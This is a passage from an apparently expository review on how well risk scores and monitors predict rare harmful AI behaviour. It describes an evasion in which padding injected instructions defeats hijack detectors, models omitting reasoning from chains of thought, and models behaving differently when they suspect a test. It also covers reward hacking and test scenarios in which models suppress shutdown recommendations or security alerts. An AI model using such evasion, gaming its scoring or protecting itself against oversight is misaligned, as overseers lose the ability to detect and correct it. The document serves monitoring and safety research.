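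The main cause was that neither model's training data included unknown tools, and the untrained inputs happened to push sessions towards the "attack" side. When Abbasi and colleagues also hid tool names at random during training, the network's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794.

This favours a few general features over many specific ones. However, an attacker can influence the feature with the largest weight among the ten, the average length of the text that tools return, because the attacker writes part of that text. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted instructions cut the sensitivity of the combined regression from 77.1% to 3.3% and that of the network to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent. If they would, an attacker could defeat both detectors with padding.

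The final test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs with mostly different tools and different attacks. Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The text classifier fell from 0.999 to 0.520. The same types of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 after training on AgentDojo, so the runs contained usable signals. But some of those signals came from how the benchmark was made. For instance, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones.

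AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, generalised to AgentDojo and AgentDrift without training on either dataset. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was nearly the same with Llama 3.3 70B (0.930) as with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934), but its precision at 2% was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was only 5.4%.

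AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs, so the 32% is uncertain (the 95% interval is 20% to 59%). Meta had also evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, which may inflate its results there. Abbasi and colleagues could not identify which difference between the two datasets made some detectors fail, because there were so many.

### Predicting harm before it happens

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) also converts its results to a stated base rate of 8%. Its monitors see only the early, innocent-looking steps of a plan and predict whether it will end in an unethical act. The 8% is roughly the share of malicious queries in real chat traffic, which the paper uses as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. That rate is probably far too high for rare harm. The table adds each result's implied likelihood ratio and the precision it would give at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

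| Monitor | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | Implied likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 6 | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% | 9 | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 95 | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 99 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | not measurable | unknown |

No monitor met the paper's standard, which was to miss at most 25% of unethical plans with a precision of at least 70%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% because it raised no false alarms. But even no false alarms on 1,000 harmless plans would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.3%. If 1 in 10,000 plans were unethical, the precision could then be as low as 2.3%. A benchmark this small can't establish that a monitor is good enough for rare harm.

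### The likelihood ratio wall

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, argues that these scores cannot pick out future violent offenders with any confidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Precision depends only on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. A precision of 50% requires a ratio of (1 − p) / p.
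2. Only 2% to 5% of released defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony before trial in most places, so the required ratio is between 19 and 49.
3. Existing scores reach ratios of about 2 to 6. In data from one Florida county, a widely used score called COMPAS flagged 39.6% of the people who reoffended violently and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3.
4. Recalibration cannot raise the ratio. It changes the stated probabilities but keeps people in the same order, so the equivalent cut-off flags the same people as before.
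5. Criminal histories and administrative records are unlikely to support a much better score.
6. A decision to detain someone calls for high confidence, for which "more likely than not" is a modest benchmark.

At a base rate of 3%, a likelihood ratio of 4.3 gives a precision of 12%. Courts would have to detain eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models, and recalibration helps no more with them than it does in court. Harmful behaviour can be much rarer in AI models, however. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a warning needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to be right half the time, compared with 19 to 49 in court.

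Pollanen adds that heavy policing lowers precision further, because harmless people in heavily policed areas accumulate more of the recorded risk factors. In a worked example, two groups have the same 3% base rate, but precision is 64% in the less policed group and 11% in the more policed one. AI monitoring could have the same problem. Security researchers and toxicologists, for example, may use the words and tools that raise a risk score, so flags would be wrong more often for them than for other users.

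The claim about poor data is much weaker for AI models than for criminal defendants. A developer can run the same prompt a hundred times and count the harmful responses, whereas a court cannot release the same defendant a hundred times and count the offences. If a prompt leads to harm in 1% of runs, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once. A developer can also read the model's activations, and a criminal record contains nothing comparable.

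Outcomes are also easier to observe with AI agents. Nobody learns whether a detained person would have offended, so the true base rate may be higher than the rate among people whom judges release. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection to the argument, though doubling the rate from 3% to 6% would still leave a required ratio of about 16. A developer can avoid the problem by letting a flagged agent continue in a simulation.

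These advantages have limits. A simulation may leave out the emails and websites that caused an agent to misbehave, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A hundred reruns will almost certainly miss behaviour that occurs once in a million runs. Access to activations provides more candidate predictors but doesn't guarantee that any of them has a likelihood ratio in the thousands.

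The combined regression for hijacked agents has a ratio of 4.0, slightly below that of COMPAS, and the neural network has a ratio of 15. A checking system at Anthropic, described below, reaches about 200. This is far higher than any ratio in Pollanen's data, but only about a fiftieth of what 50% precision requires at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

The premise that a flag needs high confidence is the easiest to drop. That requirement makes sense when a flag can put someone in jail, but a flag on an AI conversation may only trigger another check.

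### Checking the flagged cases again

In the example with 10,079 flags, suppose a more expensive judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, reads only the flagged cases, which are 1% of the total. It confirms 72 of the 80 harmful cases and wrongly confirms 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.8% to 42%, but 28 of the 100 harmful cases are now missed instead of 20.

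The two stages have likelihood ratios of 80 and 90, which multiply to 7,200. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that the ratios can be multiplied if the two stages err independently given the true label. This means the second judge must be no more likely to flag a harmless case because the first one did. Shared errors undo much of the gain. If the second judge repeats a tenth of the first stage's false alarms and judges the rest independently, precision is only 6%.

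Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the riskier actions of a programming agent before they run. The fast first stage, which is told to block when in doubt, flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage uses the same model and nearly the same prompt, but it reasons before it answers. Together, the two stages flag 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones, which raises the likelihood ratio from 11 to about 200. *Agentic Security* therefore seems to go too far when it concludes that prompting the same model twice adds nothing but delay. Anthropic measured the whole pipeline, so the combined figures don't assume that the two stages make errors independently. However, the data included only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could easily be ten percentage points higher.

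At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 2% of this pipeline's warnings would be correct. That can be acceptable here because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, in which the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.

The first stage can be very simple. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. For the same amount of human review, classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best language-model judge did.

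Builders also have to choose which cases to pass to a second classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets two thresholds on a probe's score and sends the cases between them to a language model, so moving the thresholds apart sends more cases and increases the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* instead passes on the cases closest to the median score and averages the two classifiers' scores. Choosing cases near the median suits data in which about half of the cases are positive. When harm is rare, a case in the middle of the ranking is almost certainly harmless, and the doubtful cases are near the top.

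People can serve as the second stage, but they tire quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier 89%. Testers caught it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the result is consistent with the cell-image experiment, in which people missed about half of the rare cancerous cells.

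Human review is therefore more promising when there are few flags. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and escalated about 1,000 to its staff, or at most about 1 in 10,000. Many of these were deliberate tests, and there were few enough for people to read each one carefully. The monitoring system's sensitivity is unknown, although OpenAI says the system flagged every incident that employees reported separately.

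### When a warning is worth acting on

The precision that a flag needs depends on what happens next. Let C be the cost of acting on a harmless case and B the benefit of acting on a harmful one. If a case has a probability q of being harmful, acting on it pays when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C, that is, when q is above the threshold

t = C / (B + C)

If stopping a harmful action does 1,000 times as much good as blocking a harmless one does harm, the break-even precision t is about 0.1%, and flags with a precision of 0.8% are well worth acting on. If it does only 100 times as much good, t is about 1%, so the same flags fall below the threshold and aren't worth acting on.

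*Net benefit* turns this into a measure for comparing whole policies:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)] / number of cases

The factor t / (1 − t) equals C / B, so the formula converts false alarms into the same units as harmful cases caught. The table gives the results per million cases for the worked example, assuming independent errors.

| Policy | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Net benefit if B = 100 × C | Net benefit if B = 1,000 × C |
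|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on everything | 100 | 999,900 | −9,899 | −900 |
| Act on first-stage flags | 80 | 9,999 | −20 | 70 |
| Act after both stages | 72 | 100 | 71 | 72 |

The effort of running the second check must also be subtracted. If each check counts as a hundredth of a false alarm, the 71 becomes 70. If stopping a harmful action is worth more than avoiding about 1,200 false alarms, the second stage does more harm than good, because the eight extra harmful cases it lets through outweigh the false alarms it prevents.

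A policy can have a positive net benefit without using the best cut-off. In the training sample for SAFE, the endometriosis score, 29.9% of women with two or more points had the disease, but only 19.4% of those with exactly two points did. With t at 25%, flagging women with two or more points would be better than flagging nobody, but flagging only those with three or more would be better still. Comparing cut-offs this way requires an accurate probability for each point total, and these probabilities can become wrong if the base rate changes after release.

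The benefit also depends on timing. The detectors of hijacked agents read finished sessions, so they can reveal an attack but not prevent it. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent emails stolen passwords to an attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is correct and counts towards sensitivity, but the attacker already has the passwords. B should then include only the harm that can still be prevented, for example by changing the passwords before the attacker uses them.

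## Candidate predictors of harmful behaviour

A predictor is useful only if it is available before the harm occurs and its value differs enough between harmful and harmless cases to raise the likelihood ratio. Candidates can come from the model's situation, the text it reads and writes, its activations, and its training data.

### Features of the situation

An AI model's situation includes its system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the files and messages it can read, and the tools it can use. The operator knows much of this before a run starts.

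Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how such features affect what they call unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), built 11 test environments from six basic scenarios. In one, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters spam and can mark a security alert about an AI as spam.

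The team varied 12 factors and called six of them strategic because they change how much an unsanctioned action would help an agent pursuing its own goals.

| Factor | What the team varied |
|---|---|
| *Strategic* | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal |
| Goal conflict | Whether the people in the scenario have different goals from the AI |
| Threat | Replacement of the AI, a milder threat, or none |
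| Action oversight | Whether a person will apparently review the AI's actions |
| Action efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly see the AI's reasoning |
| *Non-strategic* | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | From encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned actions |
| Independence instruction | From "act on your own" to "defer to humans" |
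| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task |
| Filler richness | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Date | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | The name of the tag that marks the AI's reasoning |

For each run, the team drew the value of each factor independently at random, to separate the factors' effects. A few combinations were impossible to build, such as a goal conflict in the spam filter. The team collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and a judge (GPT-5) labelled 132,669 of them, or 21%, as unsanctioned. That share can't be used to estimate the base rate in ordinary use. Early versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the team redesigned them until they did. It also oversampled the conditions it expected to cause trouble, with goal conflict present in 75% of runs.

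Järviniemi and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, and each function c assigns a number to every value of its factor, much as a risk score assigns points. When the team pooled several models and environments, it used the same numbers for all of them but gave each model–environment pair its own intercept, b.

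The intercepts matter a great deal because rates of unsanctioned behaviour vary widely between environments. GPT-5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 678 of 2,248 runs in one environment and in none of the 5,309 runs in the other ten. Llama 3.3 70B did so in nearly 100% of runs in one environment and 0.3% in another. Nobody knows the intercept for a new model or deployment. The twelve factors might still rank cases there, but they could not give a probability.

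#### How strong the effects are

The four factors with the largest effects were goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5.

A factor that multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5 has a clear effect but is a weak predictor. If harm is rare and half of all cases have the factor, then 60% of harmful cases have it, compared with 50% of harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A case with four independent factors of this strength would have a ratio of about 2.1, which is far too low for a reliable warning about rare harm.

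To compare the two groups of factors, the team fitted the regression with neither group, with each group alone and with both, then divided the improvement in fit between the two groups. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement on average, and for between 30% and 70% in most of the 17 models with enough data. UK AISI interprets this as evidence that some earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. Someone building a risk score doesn't need to settle that question, because a factor can predict harm whatever the model's reasons are.

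The effects also differ between models and environments, which is a bigger problem for a score. When goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect in a single model and environment, the effect went in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats and reasoning privacy were less consistent, and oversight and efficacy were less consistent still. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. A score with a single weight for this factor would be wrong for some of these model families.

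The effect of goal conflict was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in one environment, where a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When there was a goal conflict, the models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, and the judge counted this as unsanctioned. Without the conflict, they almost always sent it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had good reasons to ask. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others in which the behaviour was ambiguous, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

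Details specific to one environment could also matter a lot. The instructions about when to escalate an incident had an effect, as did a theatrical style in the security alert, but small changes of wording had almost none. For a few pairs of model and environment, the team repeated a sample of runs to estimate how much of the variation the set-up could predict. A regression with the twelve factors and the local details captured about half of this predictable variation on average, and the twelve factors alone often captured far less. A compact score made only of general features would therefore miss much of what a builder could learn by studying a particular deployment.

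### When the test is built to misbehave

Järviniemi and colleagues warn about *circular analysis*, in which researchers alter a test until a model misbehaves and then use the same test to find out why. Suppose a scenario contains a threat to shut the model down, and the model behaves well. The researchers keep rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, the model behaves well again, and they conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour.

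That conclusion may be wrong because of regression to the mean, even if every run was recorded correctly. If threats have no effect, each version of the scenario might still have a 10% chance of provoking the model through some accident of wording. The researchers keep trying versions with a threat until one provokes the model, and then they remove the threat. If that changes the text enough that the new version's chance of provoking the model is again only 10%, the misbehaviour will disappear nine times out of ten, and the threat will look like a powerful predictor.

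To reduce the problem, the team tested its changes on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and looked for changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour. This should have made the team less likely to keep a change that worked only together with a threat. The protection is incomplete because the team sampled some conditions more often than others. It received more feedback on those conditions, so it may have tuned the environments to them and underestimated the rate in the rarer ones. Järviniemi and colleagues think this bias is small.

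Random sampling also can't make an artificial scenario realistic. In 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts the team checked, and 46% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 transcripts, the model expressed a belief or suspicion that it was in a test. In one office-email environment, Haiku did so in 96% of the checked transcripts and behaved in an unsanctioned way in 89% of all runs. The factors that predict its behaviour there may not predict what it does when it believes the situation is real.

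### The text

The words of a prompt are available before the model responds, and a builder can count them without access to the model. But the same words can lead to different outcomes in different models, and attackers control the wording. Word-based predictors can also fail on unfamiliar data, as Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier did.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can search this text for signs of a harmful plan and stop the run before the model acts. This does not require access to activations. However, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) cites earlier work in which models left relevant reasoning out of the text, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a run is safe.

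### From one activation vector to thousands of candidates

Activations are available while the model is still writing. Once trained, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns them into candidate predictors in three steps:

1. The model processes a token, which is a word or part of a word. One of its layers produces a vector h, a list of several thousand numbers.
2. The SAE multiplies h by a learned matrix W, adds a learned constant to each result, and replaces negative results with zero. In the simplest design, the output is z = max(0, Wh + b). Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and most entries are zero.
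3. The model and the SAE repeat these two steps for every token, which gives a table with one row per token and one column per feature. To get one value per case, the builder summarises each column, for instance by its average or its maximum.

Wilhelm and colleagues used SAEs with 8,000 features each on the last four layers of each model, which gives 32,000 values per token. Someone building a risk score who recorded each feature's average, maximum and share of active tokens would have 96,000 candidate predictors per case. Retraining the SAEs from a different random initialization could also produce a partly different set of candidates.

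#### Monitoring reward hacking as the model writes

Wilhelm and colleagues used SAE features to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model might fill an essay with keywords because the grader counts them. The researchers trained six *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, for each of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions, the hack adapter on examples of reward hacking, and the other four on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data.

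The monitor combines each layer's SAE features into fewer dimensions, and a logistic regression turns these into a probability for each token. The monitor averages the probabilities over the tokens and then over the four layers, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5. The team trained the monitor only on the control and hack adapters, so the mixtures tested whether it would work on models it had not been trained on. The table gives the F1 score of its flags against GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers.

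| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These figures look good, but they are hard to interpret without the share of responses that GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If that share were 80%, a monitor that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.89. An F1 score also doesn't give the false-positive rate.

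The training labels are a more serious problem. The regression learned to predict which adapter produced each token, so every token from the hack adapter counted as a hack, even in an honest sentence. It may therefore have learned to recognise the adapter by its style or some other trace of its training data, rather than to detect hacking. The average score rose with the share of reward-hacking data, but it would have done so in either case. A better test would label individual responses and check whether the monitor can separate hacks from honest answers by the same adapter.

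The study also does not show whether a compact score, such as one using six well-chosen features, would work. Each of the monitor's combined dimensions can draw on all 8,000 features of a layer, so the monitor does not rely on a small set of features that a person could interpret. In most layers, 256 of these dimensions separated the two adapters better than only two dimensions did.

The best time to read the activations may differ between models. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the monitor's probability started high and declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the share of reward-hacking data. A score based only on the first hundred tokens might work for Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

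### Predicting from the training data

Some predictors are available before the harmful model exists. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model (train it further on a smaller dataset), and data with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict when this happens. Each case in their benchmark combines a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). There are 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets contain deliberate flaws and six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 are samples of two real training collections, most of them with flawed examples mixed in.

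To measure a failure mode, the team wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and had the model answer every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. Misalignment has *emerged* if the change passes two tests:

- **Significance.** The model picks the misaligned answer more often after fine-tuning, and a one-sided paired Wilcoxon test across the 200 questions gives p below 0.05.
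- **Size.** The average increase is larger than μ + K × σ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after the same model was fine-tuned on each of the six harmless datasets. The team chose K for each model so that no more than 5% of the harmless results held back for checking would pass.

The second test is needed because, with this many questions, an increase of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Even with both tests, 15% of the positive labels outside the harmless datasets came from changes of less than one percentage point. A model with a positive label therefore got measurably worse but may still misbehave rarely.

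#### A score with four predictors

Chen and colleagues' best forecaster is close to a compact risk score. It puts four predictors into a logistic regression:

| Predictor | How the team obtained it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the failure mode | How often it emerged in the derivation set | +0.96 |
| Coherence | A language model's rating of how consistently the data push towards this failure mode | −0.50 |
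| Broad spillover | The highest coherence rating for any failure mode | +2.40 |
| Susceptibility | How often the model picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

GPT-5 reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rates the dataset from the report and a sample of the data. The weights apply to standardised predictors, so each weight is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. The intercept is −1.97, so a case that is average on every predictor has a 12% chance of misalignment. If coherence and spillover are both one standard deviation above average, the chance is 48%.

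Coherence has a negative weight because it is almost the same as another predictor, spillover, with a correlation of 0.97. The weight does not show that data which push consistently towards deception make deception less likely. The weight of one predictor can mislead a reader who has not checked how that predictor relates to the others. Removing coherence raised the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.802, and removing spillover instead raised it to 0.809, so either three-predictor version would be simpler and no less accurate.

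Chen and colleagues derived the forecaster from weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, fine-tuned on nine datasets not used to fit it. Misalignment emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases. The final version, refitted with some additional cases, had an AUROC of 0.801. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one that always predicted the true base rate of 22% would score 0.173.

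Leading language models that read 100 examples and forecast directly did worse, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 0.785 when given the four predictors, but its Brier score was weaker, at 0.206. This suggests that the predictors provided most of the ranking ability and the regression made the probabilities more accurate.

Most of the forecaster's information is about failure modes and datasets. Three of its four predictors are the same for every target model, and the fourth has a small effect that is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for cases that share a dataset. Within a failure mode, the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it cannot rank them. Adding the ratings and susceptibility raises the AUROC within a failure mode to 0.792. The score may therefore help a developer choose between datasets, but it is little help in predicting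 which of two models would react worse to the same data.

The test also provides less evidence than 426 independent cases would, because six of the nine test datasets are versions of one collection of conversations. Chen and colleagues give an error range of 0.774 to 0.827 for the AUROC, which is probably too narrow because they calculated it as if the cases were independent. When they drew 200 other random splits with new models and new datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

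Finally, the outcome is a choice among written answers, which may differ from what a model does in conversation. The team used its forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, and models fine-tuned on the filtered data picked fewer misaligned answers. But when an automated auditor held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, the version trained on the filtered data was not reliably better than the one trained on the full dataset.

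### Choosing where to look

The four sources differ in what they cost and when a builder can use them.

| Source | Cost | Access needed | Earliest use | Possible false marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Cheap to record, but measuring the effects takes many runs | System prompt, files and tools | Before the run | Details of how researchers staged the test |
| Text | Very low for word counts, higher for a language-model reader | Prompt and transcript | Before the response, or during it for the reasoning | Phrases from a template |
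| Activations | Little extra computation per response, after training an SAE | The model's internal state | While the model writes | Traces of a particular fine-tuning |
| Training data | One review per dataset, but labels require fine-tuning runs | The dataset, and answers from the original model | Before fine-tuning | The way synthetic data were made |

The predictors available earliest are the least specific. A developer can use a dataset's rating to see that a model may become deceptive, but not to identify the conversation in which it will deceive someone. Developers building a risk score for conversations could use the rating to estimate the score's intercept, and use the situation, the text or the activations to distinguish between conversations. None of the studies above tested this combination.

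In practice, access may determine which predictor is used. An outside auditor usually can't read a commercial model's activations and may never see its training data. Chen and colleagues' forecaster works without activations, but the method in *From Data to Behavior* requires them, so an auditor can't apply it to many commercial models. A developer has access to both, but may not know what tools and documents its customers will connect to the model.

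False markers can come from any of the four sources. In Järviniemi and colleagues' study, a tag named SCRATCHPAD_REASONING had a small effect on the most capable models. The team suspects that the tag appears so often in safety tests that models have learned to behave differently when they see it. If so, the tag might predict behaviour in many tests but be useless in deployment, where operators have no reason to use it.

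The date and the tag name should have little influence on whether a model misbehaves, so builders could use irrelevant features like these as a check. They could add several to any test and drop the candidates that predict no better. This would remove many chance patterns, but not a marker that does predict behaviour throughout the test set. Finding such a marker requires cases that someone else produced in a different way.

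## Learning from very few harmful cases

A sparse autoencoder can supply tens of thousands of candidate predictors, but a developer may have only a dozen confirmed harmful cases for choosing among them. Adding harmless cases soon stops helping, because the precision of a predictor's weight depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, here the harmful cases.

A single yes-or-no feature is enough to see why. Let H₁ and H₀ be the numbers of harmful cases with and without the feature, and N₁ and N₀ the numbers of harmless ones. The ratio (H₁ × N₀) / (H₀ × N₁) estimates how much the feature multiplies the odds of harm, and the standard error of its logarithm is

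SE = √(1/H₁ + 1/H₀ + 1/N₁ + 1/N₀)

With ten harmful cases, five of each kind, the first two terms add up to 0.4. A thousand harmless cases, also split evenly, add 0.004, and a million add 0.000004. Either way, the true odds ratio could plausibly be 3.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. With 100 harmful cases, it could be about 1.5 times higher or lower. That is only just precise enough to detect the effects of goal instructions or goal conflict, the situational factors that changed the odds roughly 1.5-fold in the UK AISI study. For this reason, *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* notes that researchers often treat the size of the smaller group as the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome.

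### How many harmful cases a regression needs

The traditional rule is ten events per variable, meaning at least ten harmful cases for every variable considered. A developer who considers 20 variables would need 200 harmful cases, even if the final score uses only six of those variables.

The evidence for requiring ten events per variable is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compared three earlier simulation studies. One supported the rule, one found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and one found substantial problems even above ten. In the paper's own simulations, ordinary logistic regression exaggerated the effects of predictors. With six to ten events per variable, the exaggeration was 8.4% on average and 31% in the worst scenario. It also depended on the total sample size and the strength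 of the true effect, neither of which the rule takes into account.

Part of the disagreement came from *separation*, which occurs when a feature or combination of features perfectly divides the harmful cases from the harmless ones in the data. An ordinary regression then has no best answer, because a larger weight always fits better. The earlier studies detected and discarded such data sets in different ways, which changed their results. When there are more features than cases, some combination will almost always separate the two groups, so nobody can fit an ordinary logistic regression to a whole SAE dictionary and a few hundred cases. Firth's correction, a small penalty on extreme weights, keeps the weights finite. It also cut the average exaggeration from 8.4% to 0.4%.

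Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replace the rule with a calculation. It starts from the fact that even a worthless predictor improves a model's fit to the data it was built on. The usual measure of fit, the likelihood-ratio statistic (LR), rises by about 1 on average for each worthless predictor. With p candidates, about p of the improvement is therefore due to chance, and the rest is real:

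S = (LR − p) / LR

S is the *shrinkage factor*. If S is 0.9, the builder should multiply the fitted weights by about 0.9 to get good predictions for new cases. Riley and colleagues recommend at least 0.9, which means that LR must be at least ten times the number of candidates. Each case contributes −ln(1 − R²/S) to LR on average, where R² (the Cox–Snell version) measures how well the model is expected to predict new cases. Dividing the LR required by the contribution of each case gives the sample size:

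n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

As *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* specifies, p is the number of candidate weights before any selection.

The builder has to guess R² in advance. For a yes-or-no outcome its maximum is below 1, and at a base rate of 1% it is about 0.106. When earlier studies can't inform the guess, a common choice is 15% of the maximum, which *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse* describes as conservative. That gives an R² of 0.0159, and each case then contributes 0.0178 to LR. Twenty candidates require an LR of 200, so the builder needs about 11,200 cases, of which 112 would be harmful. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for 16,384 candidates, the size of one SAE dictionary described below.

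| Base rate | Cases for 20 candidates | Harmful among them | Cases for 16,384 candidates | Harmful among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,400 | 241 | 2.0 million | 197,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 11,200 | 112 | 9.2 million | 92,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 588,000 | 59 | 482 million | 48,000 |

The builder needs fewer harmful cases when harm is rarer because the calculation holds R² at 15% of its maximum, which assumes better predictors for rarer outcomes. If scores are normally distributed among both harmful and harmless cases, this corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.8 at a base rate of 1 in 100 and roughly 0.9 at 1 in 10,000. With weak predictors, the builder would need far more harmful cases than the last row shows.

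The requirement also varies between applications. Riley and colleagues give a medical example that needs at least 23 events per candidate, while *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* includes one that needs only 4.79. Riley and colleagues set two further criteria, which limit the optimism in the model's overall fit and the error in the average risk. In *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, the shrinkage criterion was always the strictest in the simulations based on 15% of the maximum R².

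#### What a penalty can do

Few builders would collect 9.2 million cases, but a *penalised* regression can produce an answer with fewer. It maximises the fit minus λ times the total size of the weights, so a weight must improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. The lasso measures total size as the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression uses the sum of their squares, which makes all of them smaller. If only a few candidates matter and have strong effects, a penalised regression may find them with far fewer cases than the formula gives.

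The penalty can't supply missing information, however, and with few harmful cases the best choice of λ can change a lot from one sample to the next. Bazna and Okumuş (2026), in *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model*, had 50 candidate predictors and 193 intensive-care patients. About half the patients became delirious, so the smaller outcome group had roughly two patients per candidate predictor. Their regression combined the lasso and ridge penalties and reached an AUROC of 0.696. A version with 11 selected predictors seemed better at 0.756, but its AUROC was 0.700 when they repeated the selection within each training portion of the data. Its probabilities were also much too extreme, and its log odds needed shrinking to about a quarter of their size.

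With even fewer events, a builder can avoid estimating separate weights. Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, studied 870 heart patients, 16 of whom caught an infection in hospital. They chose four risk factors on medical grounds and gave each one point. In an earlier analysis of the same patients, the odds of infection rose 2.48-fold with each step up the score (95% interval 1.61 to 3.82). A developer with 16 harmful agent runs could do the same if they had good reasons to choose particular features beforehand.

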